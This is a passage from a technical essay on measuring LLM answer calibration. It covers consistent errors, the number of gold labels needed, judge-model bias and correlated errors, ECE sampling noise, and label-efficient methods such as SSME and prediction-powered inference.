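How much the new-rule world matters depends on how often models repeat the same mistake. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as consistent when all 15 sampled answers had the same meaning as the model's main answer. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more, so consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

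On sets where all the wrong answers were consistent errors, a method based on agreement had AUROCs between 0.36 and 0.54. Low scores are almost guaranteed on such sets, because no right answer can have higher agreement than wrong answers that agree completely. The result for trained probes is more informative. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, a probe trained on gold labels had an AUROC of 0.92 when the wrong answers were inconsistent and 0.79 when they were consistent. Consistent errors were therefore harder to detect from the model's internal state, but the probe still did much better than chance.

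*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people had collected from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On graduate-level multiple-choice questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's 50 answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate, but its answers agreed less often. These results show that agreement can far exceed accuracy, although the error rate of 2025 models on hard questions is weak evidence about how current models do on customer questions.

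### How many labels tell the worlds apart

In the tax example, one gold label is enough because the answers are either all correct or all wrong. Suppose instead that the consistent answers are correct 90% of the time in one world and 40% in the other. The company checks eight of them at random and concludes that it is in the 90% world if at least six are correct. The chance of a wrong conclusion is 3.8% in the 90% world and 5.0% in the 40% world.

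For accuracies p and r, the number of labels that keeps both error rates at about 5% is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{1.645^2\left(\sqrt{p(1-p)} + \sqrt{r(1-r)}\right)^2}{(p-r)^2}$$

This gives 7 labels when the model's confidence is 90% and its accuracy is 40%, 19 when its accuracy is 60%, and 133 when its accuracy is 80%. A handful of labels is therefore enough to expose a widespread misconception, but detecting moderate overconfidence takes over a hundred.

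The labels have to come from answers the model gives consistently. A company that checks only low-agreement answers will never find the tax error. Random checks can also miss it if the topic is rare. If 5% of questions are about tax, the company needs 59 random labels for a 95% chance of including at least one tax question.

With these numbers, the company can learn only how accurate a group of answers is. Identifying the wrong answers in the group takes more labels, such as the few hundred per dataset that EliCal used on 2Wiki and ParaRel.

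### A judge that is worse than chance

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, simulated a case in which labels can correct only the direction of a ranking. A judge model accepts or rejects each of 500 answers ten times, and 30% of the answers are right. A beta-binomial model uses only the number of acceptances to estimate the share of right answers, the judge's error rates and the probability that each answer is right. It allows for correlation between verdicts on the same answer.

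Suppose 30% of the answers are right, and the judge accepts 40% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. If the labels "right" and "wrong" are swapped, 70% of the answers are right, and the judge accepts 70% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Both versions produce the same distribution of acceptances. Fitting the beta-binomial model without labels therefore requires assuming that the judge is better than chance, which selects the swapped version and ranks the answers backwards.

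| Share accepted: right answers, wrong answers | AUROC without labels | AUROC with 50 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 15% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 65%, 45% | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 40%, 70% | 0.27 | 0.72 |

Reversing a ranking with an AUROC of 0.27 gives 0.73, so the labels did little more than reverse the order. When the judge was better than chance, the order was already right and the labels could not improve it. The only information about each answer was its number of acceptances, and labels on other answers cannot separate two answers with the same count. EliCal's predictor reads the question, so it could learn a new ranking from its labels.

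Ten labels were too few in Zhang and Martinez's experiment with real judges, although fifty had been enough in the simulation. They tested seven open models as judges of answers that had human labels. In seven settings, all on 100 difficult items and without a reference answer, the judges accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. Labelling ten of the items in each setting raised the average AUROC only from 0.37 to 0.41. About a quarter of the answers were right, so each labelled set contained only two or three right answers, probably too few to determine the direction of the signal reliably. The same labels cut the average error in the estimated share of right answers from 0.27 to 0.04, but Zhang and Martinez had drawn them to match the true proportions, which makes the share easier to estimate.

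### A training target that used the answer key

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports a negative result on Gemma 3 4B, but its training targets used correctness, so the result is not evidence about label-free training. The preregistered prediction was that fine-tuning would make the model's stated confidence better at separating right from wrong answers. Instead, the AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy on general knowledge questions fell from 57% to 50%.

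The plan's filter caused this by removing 893 of the 2,000 questions, including nearly all those with low targets, so the model learned to output 95% almost every time. Dropping the filter afterwards was not part of the plan, but it raised the AUROC to 0.774, while a control with the targets shuffled among questions stayed at 0.501. The model then output either 5% or 95% on nearly every question. It was right on 22% of the questions where it output 5% and 77% of those where it output 95%. Accuracy still fell by 7.5 percentage points.

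The study describes its targets as self-consistency, but they count correct answers, which requires an answer key. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, self-consistency is 100% while the study's target is 5%. Counting correct answers also made the ten-sample signal close to the gold label, which explains its AUROC of 0.999. The repaired method is therefore supervised and used 20,000 verdicts. A linear probe trained on the same 2,000 questions, with one verdict each, reached an AUROC of 0.837 at its best layer and left the model's answers unchanged.

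### Bias that comparisons cannot reveal

Judge models often compare two answers, and many prefer longer or more elaborate ones. A common correction estimates this preference from the judge's own choices. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that the choices do not contain the necessary information. They use the model

$$P(\text{judge prefers } a \text{ to } b) = \sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa\big)$$

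where θ is an answer's quality, x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, c is the bias towards elaboration, and κ is the preference for whichever answer comes first. Suppose an elaborate answer beats a terse one 73% of the time, averaged over both orders with κ = 0. It may be better by one unit of quality, with c = 0. Or the two may be equally good, with c = 1. Adding any amount to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting it from c leaves all the predictions unchanged.

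Xu and colleagues found no evidence about c in any of 48 sets of real comparisons, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Corrections still produce an estimate because they assume quality and elaboration are unrelated. In sets built to satisfy this assumption, the correction helped five inexpensive judges identify more of the five best answers, raising the share by 20 to 32 percentage points. On news summaries, where people tended to rate longer ones higher, it lowered the share from 52% to 43%.

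One remedy is to show the judge a terse and an elaborate version of the same content. If the two are equal in quality, any preference between them measures the bias. This needs no gold labels, but it does require knowing that the added words don't change the quality.

The other remedy is to check the correction against a small set of trusted comparisons. Xu and colleagues apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with these comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. With ten trusted comparisons, this rule led to no harmful corrections in 6,000 trials, but they applied the correction in only 34% of the cases where elaboration was unrelated to quality. With 40 comparisons, that share rose to 59%.

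### Why a second opinion may add little

Asking the same model again adds little information, because its errors on an item tend to recur. The earlier formula for EliCal's 20 verdicts per question also applies here. If the average error correlation is ρ, even an unlimited number of verdicts is worth only about 1/ρ independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested whether different models make different mistakes, using pairs of responses with trusted labels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar measurement.

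| Source of the verdicts | Verdicts | Error correlation | Worth about |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model asked repeatedly (Zhang and Martinez) | 10 | 0.50 to 0.93 | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| Five open models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Nine judges (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

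The three frontier judges in the last row come from different companies, and each was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs. A majority vote of the three was right 93% of the time, but would have been right about 98% of the time if their errors were independent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, or 5% of the total, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that more accurate models are more likely to share their errors, so better judges may not solve the problem.

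Tan and colleagues' results are more encouraging. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. Adding a probe on a second model also improved detection of consistent errors, though both probes needed gold labels for training. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The two figures measure different things. A second model may often be right where the first was wrong, but when both are wrong on a multiple-choice question, they tend to choose the same answer. In the Colombian test, 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

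*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues for using consensus among different models. It calls the probability that they all agree on the same wrong answer the shared-error floor. No measure of agreement can detect those errors. Hossain and colleagues constructed a similar case from 2,000 pairs of responses by reversing some of the reference labels, in different patterns, while leaving every judge's vote unchanged. At least three quarters of the judges agreed on 969 pairs, and between 79% and 98% of those verdicts were correct, depending on which labels were reversed.

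## How many labels it takes to check calibration

Checking calibration can take far more gold labels than improving it. Khan and Misri fitted useful temperatures with only 40 labels, but the evidence that these temperatures work comes from all 1,065 labelled questions. Even these were too few to show whether two of the four groups of questions had been miscalibrated before the temperatures were applied.

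All the labels in a group help to set its one temperature, but checking calibration requires estimating accuracy separately at each level of confidence, because we can't assume that the remaining error has a particular shape. The gaps between confidence and accuracy that remain after the correction are also small, and small gaps take more labels to detect than large ones.

### Accuracy at one level of confidence

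Suppose a model gives many answers a confidence of 0.90, and the company labels n of them at random to find out whether about 90% are correct. If the true accuracy is p, the observed accuracy will be within a margin h of p in about 95% of such samples when

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{h^2}$$

For an accuracy of 90% and a margin of 3 percentage points, this gives 384 labels.

| True accuracy | Labels for ±5 points | Labels for ±3 points | Labels for ±1 point |
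|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 73 | 203 | 1,825 |
| 90% | 138 | 384 | 3,457 |
| 80% | 246 | 683 | 6,147 |
| 50% | 384 | 1,067 | 9,604 |

Measuring the accuracy of ten groups to within ±3 points each would take about 3,800 labels in total if their accuracies were all near 90%, and about 7,150 if their accuracies ranged evenly from 5% to 95%. These totals depend on the company using the model's confidence to choose which answers to label. If it chose answers at random, collecting 1,067 labels for a group that contains 5% of all answers would mean labelling over 21,000 answers.

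Even 384 labels may not be enough to detect a 3-point gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model reports 90% confidence but its true accuracy is 87%, the 95% interval around the observed accuracy will exclude 90% less than half the time. It takes about 1,200 labels to distinguish 87% from 90% with error rates of 5%, by the formula used earlier to tell two accuracies apart.

The company can avoid most of this labeling because its decision depends on one group, the 600 answers with a confidence of about 0.95 that it wants to leave unreviewed. Labeling 203 of them would estimate the group's accuracy to within 3 percentage points. If the company cares only about these 600 answers and not future ones, 152 labels are enough because they cover a quarter of the group.

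The calculation is simpler for very low error rates. If a model's error rate is e, the chance that n randomly chosen answers are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when e is about 3/n. If the company labels 300 answers and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 labels without an error. Even a model with an error rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, would fail the 300-label test 78% of the time by making at least one error.

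### The ECE of a perfectly calibrated model

Small samples inflate ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers a confidence of 0.8 each, exactly eight are correct only 30% of the time, and observed accuracy differs from confidence by about 0.10 on average. ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, so groups whose accuracy is above their confidence by chance do not offset groups whose accuracy is below it.

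For a perfectly calibrated model with M groups of equal size and N labels in total, the normal approximation gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ECE}] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{M}{N}}\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sqrt{p_m(1-p_m)}$$

where p is the confidence of each group. With ten groups at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, the right-hand side is almost exactly 1/√N. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore have an average ECE of about 0.10 on 100 labels, 0.05 on 400 and 0.01 on 10,000.

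Khan and Misri estimated this chance level by simulation. They kept the model's confidences, randomly marked each answer correct with probability equal to its confidence, and computed the ECE. They repeated this 300 times for each group of questions and took the 95th percentile as the floor, which a perfectly calibrated model would exceed only 5% of the time.

| Labelled items | Measured ECE | Chance floor |
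|---|---|---|
| 681 | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| 270 | 0.225 | 0.036 |
| 89 | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| 25 | 0.154 | 0.195 |

Only the first two groups exceeded their floors, and the largest group barely did. The group of 270 has a lower floor than the group of 681 because most of its confidences are close to 1, where a calibrated model's verdicts vary little.

The signed difference between a model's mean confidence and its accuracy is often easier to establish than its ECE. In the largest group, which had 681 answers, mean confidence was 5.4 points below accuracy, and the margin of error for accuracy was about 3.5 points. The model was clearly underconfident on this group, even though its ECE was barely higher than chance would produce. The signed difference misses errors that cancel, such as overconfidence at the top of the confidence scale and underconfidence at the bottom.

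Using more groups adds noise to the ECE. When Khan and Misri increased the number of groups from 5 to 20, the macro-ECE rose 17% for the original confidences (from 0.133 to 0.156) and 38% after temperature scaling (from 0.065 to 0.090). By the formula above, an ECE consisting only of noise would double, so noise seems to make up a larger share of the ECE after temperature scaling.

This is a general problem for comparisons before and after recalibration. Simulations in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) show that the upward bias is larger for better-calibrated models. For instance, if 100 answers have a confidence of 0.9 and a true accuracy of 0.8, the average measured gap is 0.100, which matches the true gap. If the true accuracy is 0.9, the average measured gap is 0.024, although the true gap is zero. A small test set will therefore understate how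 much a good correction reduced the gap.

### Subtracting the noise

Because the size of the noise is predictable, an estimator can subtract it. Kumar and colleagues study a correction from weather forecasting that works with squared gaps:

$$\hat{E}^2 = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\left[(\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m)^2-\frac{\text{acc}_m(1-\text{acc}_m)}{n_m-1}\right]$$

The second term estimates how much of the squared gap comes from sampling. In the earlier example with 100 checked answers, the three groups had gaps of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15. Their weighted squared gaps add up to 0.0215, and the correction subtracts 0.0062. The estimated error is the square root of the result, so the correction lowers it from 0.147 to 0.124, which means sampling noise inflated the uncorrected figure by almost a fifth.

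Kumar and colleagues proved that, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of labels needed to estimate the squared error E² to within 50% grows as M/E² without the correction and as √M/E² with it. For E = 0.05, these expressions equal 4,000 and about 1,260 with ten groups, and 40,000 and 4,000 with 100 groups. The correction helps because it removes the positive amount that noise would otherwise add in every group. The noise that remains is positive in some groups and negative in others, so much of it cancels.

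*V-ECE* (2026) describes an alternative that splits the labels into two sets. It uses the first set to estimate whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each level of confidence, and the second to measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in that direction. If the estimated direction is wrong at some level, the gap there counts as negative, so these mistakes can only lower the expected result. On average, the result is zero for a perfectly calibrated model and at most the true calibration error for a miscalibrated one.

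Neither method finds errors that cancel within a group. When Kumar and colleagues tested a Platt-scaled image classifier on 25,000 labelled images, the calibration error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 groups, but finer groups showed that it was at least twice as high. Sampling noise raises the measured error while grouping lowers it, and *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) argues that an estimate has to account for both. Scaling-binning avoids the underestimate from grouping by limiting the number of distinct scores.

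Making the groups ever smaller does not solve the problem for other methods. If every answer has a slightly different confidence, each group eventually contains one answer. At a confidence of 0.9, the measured gap is then 0.1 if the answer is right and 0.9 if it is wrong, so a perfectly calibrated model would have an average gap of 0.18 however many labels the company collected. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) makes the general point that a measure can be zero for a calibrated model on the full distribution without approaching zero as the sample grows.

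### When no number of labels is enough

Choosing the groups requires an assumption about how quickly the gap between accuracy and confidence can change. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023) proved in *T-Cal* that a check can fail at any sample size if the gap is only assumed to be continuous. For example, a model might be right 90% of the time at a confidence of 0.801, 70% at 0.802, 90% again at 0.803, and so on. The average gap is about 0.1, but a group wide enough to contain many labels will have an accuracy close to 80%, so the model will look calibrated.

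More labels allow narrower groups, but the accuracy could still alternate within each group. Lee and colleagues showed that a test that wrongly rejects 5% of calibrated models will, in the worst case, miss 95% of models with an error of 0.1, which is no better than ignoring the labels and rejecting 5% of models at random.

Detection becomes possible if the gap cannot change too fast. With K possible outcomes and a smoothness s, the smallest error that n labels can reliably detect is proportional to

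$$n^{-2s/(4s+K-1)}$$

For right-or-wrong verdicts, K is 2. With a smoothness of 1, the gap between confidence and accuracy changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in confidence. The smallest detectable error then shrinks as n to the power −0.4, so halving it takes about 5.7 times as many labels. With groups fixed in advance, halving the margin of error takes only four times as many. Halving the detectable error takes about 90 times as many labels when the probabilities of ten options are checked together. A company that only needs to know whether the chosen answer is correct can avoid this larger labeling requirement.

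Users can run the T-Cal test without knowing the smoothness. The test computes a noise-corrected squared error with 2 groups, then 4, then 8, and so on, and compares each result with what a perfectly calibrated model would get in simulations like Khan and Misri's. If any result is too high, the test rejects the model as miscalibrated. Each comparison uses a stricter threshold than a single test would, because every extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm.

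Lee and colleagues applied the test to image classifiers they had recalibrated in several ways. They checked one model, MobileNet-v2, with 8,000 labelled images. The test rejected the version recalibrated with a polynomial curve, which had an ECE of 1.69%, but not the isotonic version, which had an ECE of 1.76%. When ECE is this low, chance and the pattern of errors across groups can affect the result more than a small difference in ECE. Passing only means that the test found no clear evidence of miscalibration, which is weak reassurance when there are few labels.

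### Measuring the distance from calibration

The rapidly alternating model is impossible to detect partly because a tiny change in confidence can cause a large change in ECE. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) illustrates this with a model that sees only two questions, equally often, and always answers one correctly and the other incorrectly. If the model gives both answers a confidence of 0.5, its ECE is zero. If it gives the correct answer 0.501 and the incorrect one 0.499, its ECE jumps to 0.499, even though the confidences now rank the answers correctly.

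*Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the distance from calibration, which is roughly the smallest average change in confidence that would make the model perfectly calibrated. In the two-question example this is 0.001, because moving both confidences to 0.5 calibrates the model. The alternating model also has a small distance, because slight shifts can give the same confidence to answers that are right 90% of the time and answers that are right 70% of the time. But if a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 and gets 72% right, both the distance and the ECE are 0.23.

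The distance may be the more useful measure for the company. Nobody would treat an answer at 0.801 differently from one at 0.802, so errors that alternate between scores this close hardly affect which answers go to staff.

The distance is also easier to test. Hu and colleagues show that distinguishing a perfectly calibrated model from one at a distance of at least ε takes on the order of 1/ε² labels, without assuming smoothness. They prove that equivalent tests for several other measures, including binned variants of ECE, need at least on the order of 1/ε^2.5 labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. For ε = 0.05, these expressions equal 400 and about 1,800. The unknown constants could change both numbers considerably, but the difference between the measures grows as ε shrinks.

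One practical way to run the test is to estimate the smooth calibration error:

$$\text{smCE} = \sup_{w}\;\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[(y-c)\,w(c)\big]\Big|$$

Here c is the confidence, y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and w is any function with values between −1 and 1 that changes no faster than c does. The function w replaces the groups, and the formula uses the w that gives the largest error. If w is 1 everywhere, the result is the average gap between accuracy and confidence. A w that is positive at high confidence and negative at low confidence can reveal errors that cancel in that average. This maximum is always within a constant factor of the distance from calibration.

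No real model is perfectly calibrated, so the company might prefer to test whether its model's distance from perfect calibration is acceptably small. If it would accept a distance of 0.02 but not 0.05, the number of labels it needs depends on the difference between those limits and is on the order of 1/0.03², or about 1,100. Hu and colleagues count a test as successful if it is right at least two thirds of the time. Higher reliability takes more labels, which the company could use to repeat the test on new samples and take the majority result.

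### Estimating ECE from 20 labels and 1,000 unlabelled items

Unlabelled data can reduce the number of labels needed for a check, if several models score the same items. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, call their method semi-supervised model evaluation, or SSME. It treats each item as belonging to an unknown class, such as "toxic" or "not toxic" for a comment, and assumes that the classifiers' scores follow a different distribution in each class. It works as follows:

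1. Collect the scores that all the classifiers give each item, and convert probabilities to log-odds so that they have no upper or lower limit.
2. Assign a provisional class to each unlabelled item by drawing at random according to the classifiers' average score. Labelled items keep their known class.
3. For each class, estimate how common it is and how often each combination of scores occurs in it.
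4. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability that each unlabelled item belongs to each class, then go back to step 3. Shanmugam and colleagues repeat the two steps 1,000 times.
5. Draw a class for every unlabelled item from its final probabilities, compute the ECE on all the items, and average over many draws.

Steps 3 and 4 look for the class frequencies π and score distributions f that make the observed data most likely:

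$$\sum_{i\ \text{labelled}}\log\big[\pi_{y_i}f_{y_i}(s_i)\big]+\sum_{j\ \text{unlabelled}}\log\sum_k \pi_k f_k(s_j)$$

where s is the list of scores for an item. For example, if the two classes are equally common and a certain pair of scores occurs six times as often in toxic comments as in others, a new comment with those scores has a probability of 6/7 of being toxic.

Shanmugam and colleagues tested SSME on five tasks with two classes: three predictions from hospital records, one about molecules and one about toxic comments. With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled items, it estimated ECE to within 1.9 percentage points on average, compared with 3.8 for the next best method. Its effective sample size, the number of labels that would give the same error if used alone, was 539, compared with 110 for the next best method.

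The table gives the average error of the estimated ECE in percentage points. The last column gives the error from always guessing that the ECE is zero, calculated from the classifiers' true ECEs.

| Task | Labels alone, 20 | SSME, 20 | Labels alone, 100 | SSME, 100 | Guessing zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or intensive care | 11.0 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Return to the emergency department | 8.4 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
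| Hospital admission | 21.8 | 2.0 | 8.6 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Molecule inhibits a virus | 7.4 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Toxic comment | 5.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Average | 10.9 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 3.2 |

Most of the hospital classifiers were already well calibrated, so guessing an ECE of zero would have beaten the next best method. Using labels alone did badly on these classifiers mainly because ECE is biased upward. On hospital admission, the error was 21.8 points with 20 labels and 8.6 with 100, close to the 22 and 10 points that the 1/√N approximation gives for a perfectly calibrated model. The effective sample size of 539 is therefore partly due to a weak baseline, and a noise-corrected estimate from the same 20 labels might have come closer to SSME's accuracy. The toxic comment task is better evidence for SSME, because its classifiers had true ECEs of 5 to 11 points and SSME was much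 more accurate than guessing zero.

SSME's advantage over labels alone shrinks as labels accumulate. With 20 labels, the error of labels alone was on average 5.7 times that of SSME, and with 100 it was 2.2 times. On the molecule task, 100 labels alone gave a better estimate than SSME. SSME hardly improved between 20 and 100 labels, which suggests that most of its remaining error comes from its assumptions. In a simplified version that Shanmugam and colleagues analyse mathematically, unlabelled items determine where the boundary between the classes lies, and labels only determine which class is on which side. Extra labels soon stop helping with this, as they did when Zhang and Martinez used labels to reverse a judge's ranking.

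SSME assumes that the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same distribution, so the company would have to choose its 20 answers at random. It also needs several classifiers that are better than chance. On toxic comments, the error was 4.6 points with two classifiers and 2.3 with all seven. Using another standard rule to set how much SSME smooths the score distributions raised the error from about 2.3 points to between 4.0 and 6.6. On a task with nine classes, the standard version of SSME was worse at estimating accuracy than 20 labels alone.

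SSME can also misjudge which classifiers are better calibrated when they differ in quality. Six of the seven toxicity classifiers used one of two training methods, and the seventh used a third method and ranked comments less well. Its true ECE was 6.0 points, the second lowest, but SSME estimated it at 8.5, the highest. For the three worst-calibrated classifiers, SSME estimated ECEs of 6 to 7 points, when the true values were about 10. SSME infers the missing labels from the classifiers' scores, so it probably favours classifiers that agree with the majority.

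The company could apply SSME to its customer questions, with "correct" and "wrong" as the classes and stated confidence, self-consistency and a trained predictor as the classifiers. Shanmugam and colleagues did not test this use. SSME would probably count most of the consistent tax errors as correct, because all three scores could be high for those errors.

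## Using judge models to stretch a small set of labels

SSME needs several classifiers and a model of how their scores are distributed. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) can work with a single judge model and assumes only that the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same source. The judge gives a verdict on every answer, and a small random sample of gold labels shows how far off its verdicts are on average.

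### Subtracting the judge's bias

Suppose the judge accepts 62% of 10,000 unlabelled answers. Staff check another 100 answers and find that 57 are right, while the judge accepts 60 of them. The judge's acceptance rate on the checked answers is 3 points too high, so the company subtracts 3 from 62 and estimates an accuracy of 59%. Let s be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let s̃ be 1 if the judge accepts the answer and 0 if not. With n labelled and N unlabelled answers, the estimate is

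$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-\tilde s_j), \qquad \text{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\text{Var}(\tilde s)}{N}+\frac{\text{Var}(s-\tilde s)}{n}$$

The same estimate is 57% plus the difference between 62% and 60%. The judge accepted fewer of the checked answers than of the rest, which suggests that the sample was slightly harder than average, so the estimate moves up. How far it should move depends on how closely the verdicts follow the truth. A weight λ controls this:

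$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar s_n + \lambda\,(\bar{\tilde s}_N - \bar{\tilde s}_n)$$

Here the bars denote averages over the n labelled or N unlabelled answers. With λ = 1 this is plain PPI, and with λ = 0 the judge has no influence. Any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate because the two averages of the verdicts have the same expected value. With unlimited verdicts, the average over the unlabelled answers has no noise left, and the variance is

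$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[\text{Var}(s) - 2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(s,\tilde s) + \lambda^2\,\text{Var}(\tilde s)\Big]$$

This is lowest at λ = Cov(s, s̃)/Var(s̃), where it equals Var(s)(1 − ρ²)/n and ρ is the correlation between verdict and truth. Labels alone have a variance of Var(s)/n, so the judge multiplies the effective sample size by

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

100 labels are worth 133 at a correlation of 0.5, 196 at 0.7, and 526 at 0.9. More verdicts cannot raise these numbers. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, for yes-or-no verdicts, no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than the one with the best λ.

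Suppose the true accuracy in the example is 60%, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Its verdicts match the truth 86% of the time, and ρ is 0.71. The standard error is 4.9 percentage points with the 100 labels alone, 3.8 with plain PPI and 3.5 with the best weight (about 0.71). At that weight, combining the 100 labels with the 10,000 verdicts gives the same standard error as 198 labels alone.

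### The twofold limit

In this example, the judge makes far fewer mistakes than the model, yet it only doubles the value of the labels. Dorner and colleagues proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers. With such a judge, no unbiased method can make n labels worth more than 2n.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a judge also makes 100 errors. In the best case, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones. The 800 answers it accepts are all correct, so they leave no uncertainty. A rejected answer is as likely to be right as wrong, which gives it a variance of 0.25. Averaged over all answers, the remaining variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.09 without the judge, so the labels give the same precision as 1.8 times as many labels without the judge. In the worst case, the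 judge accepts everything, which also produces 100 errors but gives no information about which answers are wrong.

A high agreement rate is therefore poor evidence that a judge will reduce the number of labels needed. If a model is right 90% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of its answers at random, the judge's verdicts match the truth 82% of the time and are unbiased on average, but they save no labels. Dorner and colleagues showed that such useless judges exist at every agreement rate from 50% up to, but not including, 100%.

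Using the raw verdicts without labels can also rank models in the wrong order. If a new model is right wherever the judge is right, and also on some questions where the judge is wrong, the judge marks those extra right answers wrong. For questions with two options, this reverses the ranking of such models. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3-70B's answers to grade the ten best models on MMLU, the ranking changed considerably, even though Llama-3-70B was 79% accurate.

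They then measured ρ on two benchmarks to find the largest possible saving. On MMLU, they used a judge's own answers as the answer key for another model. The saving stayed below twofold, often well below, except when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Even GPT-4 grading Llama-3-70B did not reach a factor of two. On MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbot responses, GPT-4's choices nearly doubled the value of the experts' choices for some of the six models, but never fully doubled it. The theorem depends only on how the judge's accuracy compares with the model's, so newer judges face the same limit when they grade equally new models.

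A judge can also give a probability instead of a verdict. For this case Dorner and colleagues proved a weaker result, which covers PPI but not every unbiased method. Let b be the model's accuracy and r the recalibrated score, meaning the share of answers with that score that are right. The result assumes that r gives the actual outcome an average probability no higher than b. That average equals 1 − 2E[r(1 − r)], and E[r(1 − r)] is the variance that remains once the score is known, so the saving is at most

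$$\frac{b(1-b)}{\mathbb{E}[r(1-r)]} \le \frac{b(1-b)}{(1-b)/2} = 2b$$

If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 2/ε, so a judge that makes half as many mistakes could reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of four. On MMLU, with Llama-3.1-405B as the judge, using its probabilities instead of its verdicts always increased the saving. The saving was slightly more than twofold for Llama-3-70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge, but less than twofold for GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and the stronger Claude 3.5.

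A judge's scores can rank answers well and still waste labels if their scale is off. *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* (van der Laan and van der Laan, 2026) recalibrates the scores on the labelled sample, using either a straight line or isotonic regression, and averages the recalibrated scores over all answers. In large samples, the straight line is equivalent to choosing the best λ, and isotonic regression gives the lowest variance of any map that never decreases. In the paper's experiments, the recalibrated versions often beat plain PPI and roughly matched or beat PPI with a tuned weight. Isotonic regression can't improve on a straight line for yes-or-no verdicts because there are only two values to correct. The line is also more stable with few labels, as with the recalibration maps for confidence.

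Larger savings are possible when a strong judge grades a weaker model, or when judging is much easier than answering, such as when the judge can run tests on code that was hard to write. Splitting the questions into groups and applying PPI within each helps less. For frontier models, Dorner and colleagues found that this rarely cut the number of labels needed by more than half, compared with using labels alone on the same groups.

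With SSME, 20 labels were worth 539, or 27 times as many. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only unbiased estimates of an average from one judge's verdicts. SSME combines several classifiers, which together may predict the true labels better than any one of them. It also assumes a model of their scores, so its estimates can be biased. The theorem's limit does not apply to biased estimates, since an estimate fixed at 60% accuracy has no variance and needs no labels.

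### Correcting for the judge's error rates

PPI subtracts a single number, the judge's average bias. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, instead estimate two error rates and work backwards from them. If the judge accepts a share u of right answers and rejects a share v of wrong ones, it accepts a = θu + (1 − θ)(1 − v) of all answers when the accuracy is θ. Solving for θ gives

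$$\theta = \frac{a+v-1}{u+v-1}$$

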